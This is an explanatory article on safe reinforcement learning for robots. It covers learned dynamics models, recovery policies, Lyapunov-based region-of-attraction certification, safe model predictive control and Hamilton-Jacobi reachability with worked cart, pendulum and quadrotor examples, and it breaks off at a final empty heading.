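# Safe reinforcement learning with learned dynamics models and recovery policies

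## What a safe state is and why a robot must learn its own dynamics

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error while avoiding certain failures. This matters especially for physical robots, because a robot may break a joint in its first fall, long before it has enough experience to avoid falling, whereas a simulated one can fall ten thousand times without damage. One family of methods learns from data how the robot moves, or how likely an action is to end in failure, and uses this to keep the robot in states from which it can still avoid failure. Many of these methods add a second controller, called a recovery policy, which takes over when the first one moves the robot toward failure.

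In reinforcement learning, at each time step the robot is in some state *s*, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and a policy π maps that state to an action *a*, such as a set of motor torques. The dynamics then take the robot to its next state, and a reward function gives the step a numerical score. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) states the usual objective as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Later rewards therefore count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps late keeps about 37% of its weight. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

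This objective distinguishes a fall from a slow walk only by the amount of reward each receives. A designer can subtract points for falling, but a large enough reward elsewhere will outweigh the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can add a separate violation signal that equals 1 in every state they have declared a failure and 0 in all others. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the goal is to maximise the return among policies that respect a limit on the violation signal.

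### Admissible, invariant and recoverable states

The violation signal changes to 1 only after a failure has happened. Before that, there is usually a period when the robot has not yet broken a constraint but can no longer avoid breaking one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) starts its account of safety from this point, that satisfying a constraint now does not guarantee satisfying it later.

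Take a cart that rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² at most. A cart with speed *v* and braking rate *a* covers v²/(2a) before it stops, here 4/4 = 1 m. Suppose it is 0.9 m from the wall. It touches nothing, and the violation signal reads 0. If it brakes as hard as it can from this moment on, it still hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. In general the cart can stop in time only if

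v² ≤ 2ad,

where *d* is the distance to the wall.

The admissible set contains every state that currently violates no constraint, so the cart's state is admissible at any speed as long as the cart has not reached the wall. An invariant set is one that the robot, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. For example, a cart at standstill with its brakes on stays at standstill. A recoverable state is one from which a given recovery policy can bring the robot into an invariant set without violating a constraint on the way. When the recovery policy is full braking, the recoverable states are exactly those that satisfy the inequality.

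*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the same system to show why the admissible set alone cannot serve as a safe region. A cart at the boundary with any positive speed will cross it, because its brake is limited. A cart in the recoverable set can stay in that set by braking. When it brakes over a short distance Δ, v² and 2ad both fall by 2aΔ, so the inequality between them still holds.

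Whether a state is recoverable depends on the recovery policy. If the policy brakes at only 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop, so a state 1.5 m from the wall is unrecoverable under that policy, although harder braking would avoid the collision. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid failure forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines this as avoiding failure at all times with probability 1. A method that fixes one recovery policy therefore works with a subset of the viability kernel, and the size of that subset depends on how good the policy is.

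Eisele and colleagues call every state that is not a failure "safe", even that of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. They note that other authors use the word only for viable states. Below, "safe set" has the stricter meaning: the states, or state-action pairs, from which a method can avoid a violation, according to a proof or an estimate.

### Why the dynamics must come from data

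The inequality for the cart contains the braking rate, so the safe set is a fact about the cart's dynamics as much as about the wall. An appendix to *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives the stopping distance of a car for which a resistance proportional to the square of the speed adds to constant braking:

(1/2b) ln(1 + (b/a)v²),

where *b* is the strength of the resistance. With a = 2 m/s², v = 2 m/s and b = 0.5 per metre, the distance is about 0.69 m. This cart can stop from 0.9 m and the first one cannot, though their speeds, distances and brakes are identical. Conversely, a learned braking rate that is too high would put the estimated boundary too close to the wall.

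For a robot in the open, whether a state is safe depends on more than speed and distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) also lists orientation, motor limits, sensor range and the motion of obstacles. Given all of these, reachability analysis can compute which states still allow the robot to continue safely, but the accuracy of the result is limited by that of the assumed model.

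Engineers often have such a model from physics, but it is often incomplete. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give the example of a payload whose mass distribution is unknown. Contact is even harder to model, because when a foot lands, the forces change abruptly and depend on friction and on how far the ground yields. Gears also wear and battery voltage drops, so a model that was accurate in the laboratory becomes less accurate over time. When the input is a camera image, no textbook equation predicts the pixels of the next frame from those of the current frame and a motor command. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) adds that a robot that learns on its own hardware can adapt to changing surroundings and exploit dynamics that its designers did not model.

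A robot can use prior knowledge when learning its dynamics. Brunke and colleagues and Schoellig and colleagues both write the dynamics as the sum of a nominal model, which holds the prior knowledge, and a remainder to learn from data. If there is no prior knowledge, the nominal model is zero. The robot needs data to find the boundary of the safe set, but the most informative data may lie close to that boundary or beyond it, so collecting it may be unsafe. Researchers are therefore interested in models that also indicate how reliable each prediction is.

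### Three kinds of learned model

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing data, the designer chooses a kernel κ, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. Conditioning on the data then gives, for any new input *z* (a state together with an action), a posterior mean μ(z), which is the best prediction, and a posterior standard deviation σ(z), which measures the remaining doubt. For one output dimension, Schoellig and colleagues give

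μ(z) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y  and  σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k.

Here *y* lists the measured remainders that the nominal model failed to predict, σₙ² is the noise variance, and *I* is the identity matrix. *K* holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and *k* holds those between the training inputs and *z*. With one data point, a noise variance of 0.01 and κ(z, z) = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1 at the data point. Far from it, where *k* is close to zero, the standard deviation returns to 1 and the prediction returns to that of the nominal model.

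The second formula does not contain *y*, so the standard deviation depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A measurement far from the model's prediction therefore does not widen the band unless someone refits the kernel. This is one way a Gaussian process can be overconfident. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a car crosses wavy terrain and the data have a gap. With the wrong kernel settings, the model predicts the wrong height with too little uncertainty. Fitting time is another limit because it grows with the cube of the number of data points.

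An ensemble of neural networks scales further. The designer trains several networks to predict the next state, typically with different random starting weights, and compares their predictions. The networks tend to agree where data were plentiful and differ elsewhere, so a wide spread is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. Eisele and colleagues measure the part of the prediction's uncertainty that comes from lack of data, and they trust the model only at state-action pairs where it stays below a threshold. No formula like the one for σ(z) justifies using the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues say that reliable uncertainty estimates for networks remain a non-trivial problem. Networks with the same architecture and training data can also agree on a wrong answer.

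When the robot sees only images, predicting every pixel is wasteful. A latent world model instead compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state, and learns how actions change it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues applied this idea to planning from pixels in 2019. A method can then check predicted sequences of latent states for danger. However, the vector's coordinates have no given physical meaning, so the designer cannot define the failure set by a distance or an angle. The method must also learn which latent states count as failures.

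In all three kinds of model, uncertainty can come from noise or from too little data. Suppose five networks predict the cart's position after one second. If each predicts 0.80 ± 0.05 m, the uncertainty comes from noise, such as gusts, sensor error or an uneven floor. More data will improve the estimate of the noise but will not remove it. If two networks predict 0.6 m and three predict 1.0 m, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data and shrinks as more is collected. A method that confuses the two may repeatedly send the robot back to a place that is merely noisy, or permanently avoid a harmless place that it has never visited. The Gaussian process represents the two separately, with σ(z) for uncertainty about the function itself and σₙ for the added noise.

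In their basic form, all these models predict one step at a time. Predicting whether the cart will stop therefore requires feeding each prediction back into the model to get the next one, and the errors accumulate.

### How strong a safety claim can be

Methods called "safe" also differ widely in how strictly they enforce constraints. Brunke and colleagues rank them in three levels. At the lowest level, a method only encourages the robot to satisfy the constraints. At the second, the constraints hold with a stated probability, and at the highest, they always hold.

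The weakest of the claims with a definite content limits the expected number of violations, usually with discounting:

E[Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ)] ≤ ξ,

where *c* is the violation signal and ξ the budget. Most constrained reinforcement learning takes this form, because the left side has the same structure as the return and the same algorithms can estimate it. But an average says little about a single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which one action earns a unit of reward and a unit of damage each time, and the other action does neither. Under an expected-damage limit of *c*, the best policy picks the damaging action with probability c/(1 + c). With a limit of 5, one episode in six then ends with no damage at all, and more than one in eight ends with over ten units, at least twice the limit. Discounting loosens the claim further. At γ = 0.99, a violation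 at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step can satisfy a budget of 0.01.

A stronger claim bounds the probability of any violation during an episode: P(some sₜ is a failure) ≤ δ. Brunke and colleagues instead define their middle level with a bound at each step. If steps are independent, a robot that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps.

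The two claims are connected through a fact that Wachi and colleagues use: the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected undiscounted number of violations. If the expected number is below 0.01, so is the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this fact, so that an ordinary cumulative constraint implies the probabilistic one over a fixed horizon. With a discount factor γ below 1, the bound is slightly off, but the error vanishes as γ approaches 1, and a tighter constraint corrects for it. A low violation probability does not guarantee a low expected number of violations. For example, a robot that fails in 1% of episodes but then spends 100 steps on the floor has an expected count of 1 and a violation probability of 0.01.

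The strongest claim is that no violation occurs under any allowed disturbance. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes the corresponding safe set as the outcome of a game between the controller and the disturbance. The set contains the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. If a tailwind can take up to 0.4 m/s² off the cart's braking, the cart must start braking at 1.25 m instead of 1 m, even on days without wind. This claim is useful when a single failure would be catastrophic, but *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that it requires accurate models and a willingness to accept cautious behavior. It also requires a bound on the disturbance. Eisele and colleagues assume unbounded noise, so they claim safety only with high probability over a finite horizon.

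Safety guarantees based on learned models often combine a probabilistic claim with an absolute one. A proof may show that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty band with probability 1 − δ, and that no violation can occur if they do. The probability can refer to different things in different theorems. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it only limits expected cost, so individual runs may still exceed the limit.

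### Task policy and recovery policy

Many methods split the work of earning reward and avoiding failure between two policies, though a single policy can try to do both. The task policy learns the job and proposes an action at every step. The recovery policy only has to move the robot away from danger, and it is usually called a backup policy when an engineer designs it by hand. A safety filter, or shield, checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) stresses that such a filter can sit around any task policy, so the task policy needs no safety proof of its own.

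In the model-predictive form of shielding described by Schoellig and colleagues, the shield simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy from there on. If the simulated robot stays within the constraints, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it overrides the action and the backup policy acts. Suppose the cart is 1.1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, with a new decision every 0.1 s. This state is recoverable, but if the task policy coasts, the cart will be at 0.9 m by the next decision and no longer recoverable. The shield must therefore override now, rejecting this pair of state and action. In a fully learned method, a dynamics model can replace the simulator, or a safety critic can score the pair directly by estimating the discounted chance of a future violation. The state-action pairs that trigger the switch to the backup policy form the recovery set.

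The recovery set must be large enough to keep the robot from crashing but small enough to leave the task policy something to practise. Eisele and colleagues start with a cautious filter that keeps the robot where the model's uncertainty is low. Retraining the model on data collected there expands the low-uncertainty region, and the next filter can permit more within it.

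## Gaussian-process models with Lyapunov and predictive-control proofs

For small systems, researchers can prove that a safe region can grow with the data in this way. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a robot that models its dynamics with a Gaussian process. In the paper's setting, the robot is safe as long as it stays in states from which its current policy can return it to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright.

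### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A region of attraction is an invariant set from which every trajectory under the given policy converges to the goal state. For a pendulum that a motor balances upright, the region contains small tilts but not those at which the motor is too weak to overcome gravity.

Checking directly that trajectories stay in a region and converge to the goal would mean following every trajectory forever. With a Lyapunov function, it is enough to check single steps. The function assigns each state *s* a number V(s), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The states with V(s) ≤ ℓ form a level set. If V falls in one step from every state in the level set except the goal, a trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above ℓ. If the dynamics are also continuous, the trajectory converges to the goal. For mechanical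 systems, the total energy is often a good candidate for V.

In a system with one state variable and the dynamics s′ = s + 0.5s³ + a, where s′ is the next state, any deviation from zero grows without an action. Under the policy a = −0.5s, the next state is 0.5s + 0.5s³. From s = 0.8 the state moves to 0.66, 0.47 and 0.29, while from s = 1.1 it moves to 1.22 and 1.51 and keeps growing. With V(s) = s², V falls exactly where 0 < |s| < 1, so every level set V(s) ≤ ℓ with ℓ < 1 is a region of attraction.

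### Growing the region from data

A robot that does not know the cubic term has to check the fall in V with a learned model. Berkenkamp and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the unknown error of a prior model. With high probability, the true next state then lies within βσ(s, a) of the predicted one, where β sets how many standard deviations the confidence interval extends. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then V at the next state is at most

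U(s, a) = V(predicted next state) + L_V·β·σ(s, a).

If U(s, π(s)) is below V(s) throughout a level set, the level set is a region of attraction with high probability. No computer can check infinitely many states one by one, so the method checks a grid and requires a larger fall at each grid point:

U(s, π(s)) < V(s) − L_Δ·τ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constant L_Δ = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V bounds how quickly the change in V can vary between states. L_f and L_π bound the steepness of the dynamics and the policy.

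For the system above, with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1, the bounds are L_V = 2, L_f = 2.5 and L_π = 0.5, so L_Δ = 9.5. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.095 at each grid point. Even with a perfect model, this holds only for |s| between about 0.38 and 0.94. With τ = 0.001, it holds for |s| between about 0.11 and 0.995. On any grid, the condition fails close to the goal, where V is smaller than the required fall. The analysis avoids this problem by treating the initial policy's region as safe from the start.

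The learning loop then runs as follows:

1. The robot starts with a policy that stabilises it near the goal and a small region in which this policy is safe.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy by gradient descent to lower the predicted cost of the task, with a penalty wherever V might not fall.
3. It computes U for the new policy and finds the largest ℓ for which every grid point in the level set passes the check.
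4. Among the state-action pairs with U(s, a) ≤ ℓ, it picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The robot goes to that state under the current policy and tries the action.
5. The algorithm refits the Gaussian process with the new measurement and returns to step 2.

The action in step 4 may raise V, as long as the next state is still in the level set. The current policy then brings the robot back toward the goal, so it also serves as the recovery policy. If an update in step 2 shrinks the certified region, the robot can switch back to the previous policy, whose guarantee still holds.

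### What the assumptions provide

Each part of the argument depends on something the designer must know in advance. The most demanding assumption is a bound on the smoothness of the unknown error. The designer must supply a number B that limits the error's norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates, which is a measure of how complex the function is. The width of the confidence intervals then follows from

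β = B + 4σₙ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σₙ describes the measurement noise and γ is the most information that this many measurements could give about the error. With B = 2, σₙ = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 4.0. In return, the intervals contain the true dynamics at all states and actions, and after every refit, with probability at least 1 − δ. Smoothness also makes it possible to extend the result from the grid points to the states between them. If the true error is rougher than B allows, the intervals may miss it, and the data collected so far need not reveal this.

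The proof also assumes a known Lyapunov function V, so stability can be checked one step at a time instead of over an infinite trajectory. A poor choice of V shrinks the certified region but does not make it unsafe. If the true region is long and narrow and the level sets of V are round, the largest level set that fits will miss most of the region. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the expected future cost of the task as V because it is a Lyapunov function whenever the cost is positive away from the goal.

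The initial safe policy gives the robot a safe region in which to collect its first data. Without it, the method could not certify any first action as safe. Engineers can often design such a policy from a physical model, because most models are accurate near the operating point and get worse farther away. The method also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the robot can measure its full state.

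Under these conditions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, throughout learning, every certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction and every exploratory action leads to a state inside that region. After a finite number of measurements, the robot has also explored at least as much as an idealised learner that starts from the same safe set and knows V at the next state up to a small error. The practical algorithm lacks this exploration guarantee, which holds only for a version that needs too much computation to run.

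### The pendulum and the reviewers

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large tilts. The prior model underestimated the mass and left out friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. The policy they trained was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay within the true safe region. The new policy also balanced the pendulum much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

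This run does not meet all the premises of the proof. It sets β to 2 instead of using the formula, in order to learn from fewer data. The paper acknowledges that V is then highly likely to fall at each individual state, but not at all states jointly. The formula could give a value of 2 only if B were smaller than 2, since the other term is positive. The run's success is evidence that the method tolerates narrower intervals on this pendulum, but the theorem's probability does not apply to it.

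The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per axis, the pendulum's two state variables (angle and angular velocity) give 10,000 grid points. A cart with a pole has four state variables and needs 100 million, and a quadrotor with 12 needs 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the check does not have to run in real time, since the robot can keep using an earlier certified policy while the check runs. For larger systems, they suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

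The machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) published three reviews with the paper. One reviewer was unconvinced by the point about real time, because the runtime could still be exponential in the number of dimensions. Another thought the algorithm offered a good framework but did not think it would be "all that useful in application exactly as it is presented", and asked for an example of a real system that would benefit. The same reviewer noted that using the task's cost as the Lyapunov function makes it hard to describe tasks in which the most rewarding states lie next to the dangerous ones. An example would be a racing car that is fastest at the edge of the track. The remaining reviewer recommended rejection, called the experiment a simple toy domain and doubted that guarantees of this type are useful.

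The objections about scale have proved better founded than the doubt about the guarantees. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, showed how to estimate a region of attraction through safe experiments, but only for a fixed policy. The 2017 method lets the policy change during learning, which reinforcement learning requires.

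### Planning a way back instead of checking a grid

A controller can check only the trajectories it is about to follow, rather than certify a whole region in advance. In model predictive control, the controller plans actions for the next *T* steps, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) combines this with a Gaussian process and requires every plan to include a safe way back.

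They assume that an engineer supplies a small terminal safe set and a backup policy that will keep the robot in the admissible set forever once it is in the terminal set. For a self-driving car, the backup policy could be a simple controller that holds the car near the middle of its lane. A region of attraction within the admissible set would qualify as a terminal set, and the pendulum experiment below uses one.

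#### Regions that contain the trajectory

A learned model gives an interval for the next state, so from the second step on, the controller has to predict from a set of possible states. Koller and colleagues represent each set as an ellipsoid, described by a centre and a shape matrix, that contains all the states the robot might be in at that step.

To get from one ellipsoid to the next, they approximate the known part of the dynamics by a linear function around the centre. A linear function maps an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, so this part is exact. They then treat the Gaussian process's prediction at the centre as if it applied to the whole ellipsoid. If *r* is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid, the total error in each coordinate is at most

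βσ + ½L_h·r² + L_g·r.

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second accounts for the curvature of the known part, whose slope changes at a rate of at most L_h, and the third accounts for the variation of the unknown part, whose slope is at most L_g. The next ellipsoid contains the linear prediction plus any error within these limits.

These sets can grow quickly. Suppose there is one state variable, the known part of the dynamics is s + a, the unknown part has a slope of at most 0.2, and βσ is 0.02 everywhere. The ellipsoid is then an interval, and each step changes its half-width *r* to 1.2r + 0.02. If the starting state is known exactly, the half-width is about 0.11 after 4 steps and 3.7 after 20.

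Much of this growth occurs because the plan includes no corrections for the robot's deviations, although the robot will make them. Koller and colleagues therefore add a feedback term to each planned action. If the action in the example includes −0.5 times the deviation from the centre, the known part halves each deviation. The unknown part now adds slightly more error, about 0.22r, because the action varies too. The half-width becomes 0.72r + 0.02 and stays below 0.073 however long the plan is.

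A plan is safe if every ellipsoid lies inside the admissible set and every action, including its feedback, is within the motor's limits. Each constraint has a flat boundary, such as "the cart's position must stay below 3", so a short formula is enough to check whether an ellipsoid crosses it.

#### Why the plan must end in the terminal set

A plan that satisfies the constraints for *T* steps can still end in an unrecoverable state, such as a cart moving at full speed just in front of a wall. Koller and colleagues therefore require the last ellipsoid to lie entirely in the terminal safe set, where the backup policy can take over for as long as necessary.

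With this constraint, the solver sometimes returns no plan, either because the new ellipsoids are too large or because it fails to find a solution that exists. The robot then continues with the last plan that worked. If a plan made at time 0 contains four actions and the solver fails at times 1, 2 and 3, the robot applies the second, third and fourth actions of that plan. If the solver still fails at time 4, the robot, now inside the terminal set, switches to the backup policy. As soon as the solver succeeds, the robot switches to the new plan.

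A safe action exists at every step, by induction. At the start, the robot is in the terminal set, and the stored plan consists only of the backup policy, which is safe there by assumption. Suppose that the robot has a safe stored plan at time *t* and applies the plan's first action. If the solver finds a new plan at time *t* + 1, its ellipsoids contain the true trajectory, satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set, so the new plan is safe. If the solver finds none, the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set, and the backup policy can continue from there. In both cases, the robot has a safe stored plan at time *t* + 1.

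The planning problem need not always have a solution for the argument to hold, but the confidence intervals must hold simultaneously for all models fitted during learning. A stored plan relies on the intervals of the model that produced it, even after the robot refits the model. If all these intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, then the probability that every plan is safe is also at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of steps.

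#### Safety and performance in one plan

Returning to safety may take only a few steps, but an action's effects on the task may take much longer to appear. Koller and colleagues therefore make two plans at once, which must begin with the same action. The safety plan uses the ellipsoids, while a longer performance plan of *H* steps uses an approximate prediction to minimise the cost.

Planning for the task and safety together avoids a problem that can arise when an agent first chooses the best action for the task and then replaces it with the nearest safe one, as many safety filters do. In a small example from the paper, an agent stands at 0 on a line and can move one step left, one step right or not at all. The left position has the highest reward but is forbidden, the right one has a smaller reward, and 0 has none. The task planner proposes a move to the left. The nearest safe action is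 to stand still, so the agent stays at 0 forever, although a step to the right would be safe and rewarding.

### Experiments with predictive control

Koller and colleagues first experimented with a simulated pendulum, 0.5 m long and weighing 0.15 kg, where the only goal was to learn its dynamics without letting it fall. They compared safety plans of one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave the terminal set, and learning soon stalled. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was initially so large that only very cautious actions kept it inside the terminal set, which slowed exploration. The best length depends on how much the model has already learned, so Koller and colleagues suggest increasing it during operation.

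In the second task, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole to a position 0.4 units short of the end of its rail. Reaching the end of the rail or letting the pole hit the floor counted as a failure. The experiment consisted of eight learning episodes of 50 steps each and was run six times. The paper compared its method, SafeMPC, with a cautious predictive controller that also used a Gaussian process and tried to satisfy the constraints with high probability, but had neither a terminal set nor a stored plan. SafeMPC used a two-step safety plan.

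| Steps in the performance plan | Cautious controller: failed episodes | Cautious controller: final cost | SafeMPC: failed episodes | SafeMPC: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The final cost measures how far the cart was from its target during the last episode, counting only runs without a failure. With 15-step plans, SafeMPC had no failures, and its final cost was about 7% higher than the cautious controller's. With 5 or 10 steps, SafeMPC stayed safe but performed the task poorly. The cautious controller failed with short plans because it did not account for the long-term danger of an action. With 15 steps, it often found no valid plan and had no fallback, whereas SafeMPC can use its stored plan in that case.

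Each setting has 48 episodes (eight in each of six repetitions), so the cautious controller's failure rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failed episodes. Even zero failures in 48 independent episodes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The table is therefore evidence that a terminal set and a stored plan are useful, but 48 episodes are too few to confirm a very small failure probability.

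The theorem does not confirm it here either, because Koller and colleagues again set β to 2. They also computed their backup policies from a linear approximation of the true dynamics, which a real robot would not know, rather than of the prior model. For the pendulum, they chose a terminal set inside the true region of attraction. The experiments therefore test how well the planner works when it has a reliable backup policy, but they do not show how to obtain one.

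### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work relies less on hand-made Lyapunov functions. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds the function from a quadratic term plus a neural network trained on data. Training doesn't guarantee that the function meets the Lyapunov conditions, so a separate program called an SMT solver checks them formally. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends this approach to systems with random disturbances, where a state belongs to the region if it reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Its neural function certified a larger region than a conventional polynomial one. However, generating the training data and verifying the result both require much more computation as dimensions are added, so learned functions still face the difficulty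 that the NIPS reviewer raised about the grid.

For predictive control, researchers have looked for prediction sets that grow more slowly. In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) warn that ellipsoids propagated through linearised dynamics can grow exponentially. They compute a distance measure under which a feedback controller brings neighbouring trajectories closer together. The possible states then lie in a tube around the predicted trajectory, and the controller only has to track one extra number, the tube's width. The method also handles bounded disturbances, which Koller and colleagues exclude. It guarantees that a new plan exists at every step, even after new data have changed the model, because updates never widen the tube. The controller ensures this by keeping several of the Gaussian processes it has fitted and intersecting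 their confidence intervals.

Dubied and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and encounters hard-to-model air effects near the ground. Their proof still requires the smoothness bound B. They concede that a rigorous bound that is not overly cautious is generally hard to obtain, and that in practice one estimates a lower bound from data and adds a margin. For some systems, one may not find a suitable distance measure, and the method then cannot be used.

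A controller can also draw complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and simulate its plan under each one. Each simulated trajectory follows a single consistent function, which avoids assuming a separate worst-case error at every step. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) shows that a finite number of draws is enough to build a set that contains the true trajectory with high probability, and tests the resulting controller on two numerical examples.

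*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to training a policy, which must satisfy a limit on expected cost in every sampled function. For the proof, at least one sample must be close to the true dynamics everywhere. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples *M* satisfies

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where *d* is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With B = 1, φ = 3 and δ = 0.01, two state variables require about 5,000 samples and four require about 5.5 million. The exponential cost of the grid thus returns as an exponential number of samples. The authors report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They also ran a version with an ensemble of neural networks on high-dimensional simulated tasks, and showed safe online learning on physical hardware. Their theorem covers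 the Gaussian-process version only.

The need for a safe start has proved hard to avoid. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one policy stays within the cost limit, with some margin, under every dynamics function that prior knowledge allows. The paper argues that no policy could count as safe without such knowledge, but the knowledge can come from a simulator or earlier data instead of a physical model. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires only a stabilisable linear approximation of the system. A Gaussian process learns the remaining dynamics during operation. The method has a safety proof, but its experiments are simulations.

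## Reachability with a learned disturbance bound on a quadrotor

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safe set and a recovery policy from the dynamics and the failure states. The set is the largest that the assumed dynamics allow. The method doesn't need the Lyapunov function that Berkenkamp and colleagues require from the designer, or the terminal set with a backup policy that Koller and colleagues require. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) combined this computation with a Gaussian process in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They tested it on physical quadrotors, which learned to follow a path that came within 10 cm of the floor.

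### Safety as a game

Reachability treats whatever the model leaves out as an opponent. At every moment, the controller picks an action to keep the robot away from failure, and the opponent tries to cause failure by picking a disturbance, such as a gust, from a bounded set. The opponent sees the controller's current action before choosing the disturbance. Real wind does not react to a controller, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for any action the controller picks.

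To score the game, the designer defines a safety margin l(s), for example the distance from state *s* to the nearest failure, with a negative sign inside the failure set. The value V(s) is the lowest margin that the robot will ever reach from *s* if both sides play optimally. The safe set contains the states with V(s) ≥ 0. In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(s) = min( l(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) ),

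where s′ is the state that follows from *s*, the action *a* and the disturbance *d*. A state's value is thus the smaller of its present margin and the best value that the controller can secure next. The computation starts at the end of a time horizon, where V equals l, and works backwards. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation.

Suppose a cart moves toward a wall in one-second steps. In each step it advances by its speed and can then slow down by 1 m/s. Its margin is its distance to the wall. If it starts 3 m away at 2 m/s, it is 1 m away at 1 m/s after the first step and stops exactly at the wall after the second, so the value is 0. If it starts 2 m away at 2 m/s, it reaches the wall still moving at 1 m/s and would end up 1 m beyond it, which is a margin of −1 m. The recursion carries this −1 back to the starting state, whose value is min(2, −1) = −1 although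 its present margin is 2 m.

Allowing for a stronger disturbance shrinks the safe set, as with the cart in a tailwind. If the disturbance bound is too wide, the quadrotor has little room to learn, but if it is too narrow, the quadrotor can hit the floor.

### From flight data to a safe set

Fisac and colleagues start from a rough physical model of vertical flight:

acceleration = k_T·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(s).

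Here *u* is the thrust command between 0 and 1, and d(s) is everything the model leaves out. They found the constants k_T and k₀ by putting the quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much the reading dropped at each command. The state is only altitude and vertical speed, because a separate on-board controller kept the vehicle stable sideways. Touching the floor or the 2.8 m high ceiling counts as a failure.

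Every measured acceleration gives a sample of *d*. If the model predicts 0.5 m/s² and the vehicle accelerates at 0.2 m/s², the sample is −0.3 m/s². A Gaussian process fitted to these samples yields a 95% interval for *d* at each state, and the opponent may choose any disturbance within it. A program solves the game on a grid of altitudes and speeds and stores V and the recovery policy in tables. While V is positive, the task policy can apply any action. At the edge of the safe set, the recovery policy takes over and applies the action that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance in the interval.

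As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum run, the 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that all intervals hold at once can be far lower. However, the intervals do not need to hold everywhere. The states where V equals some number α ≥ 0 form a closed curve if the state has two variables and the safe set is bounded. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the true disturbance lies within its interval all along this curve, the recovery policy can keep the robot inside the curve forever. To get out, the robot would have to cross the curve, where the recovery policy can counter every disturbance in the interval. The quadrotor can therefore stay safe even if the model is wrong near the floor, provided that the model is right along some curve further in and that the recovery policy takes over in time.

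### Checking the bound in flight

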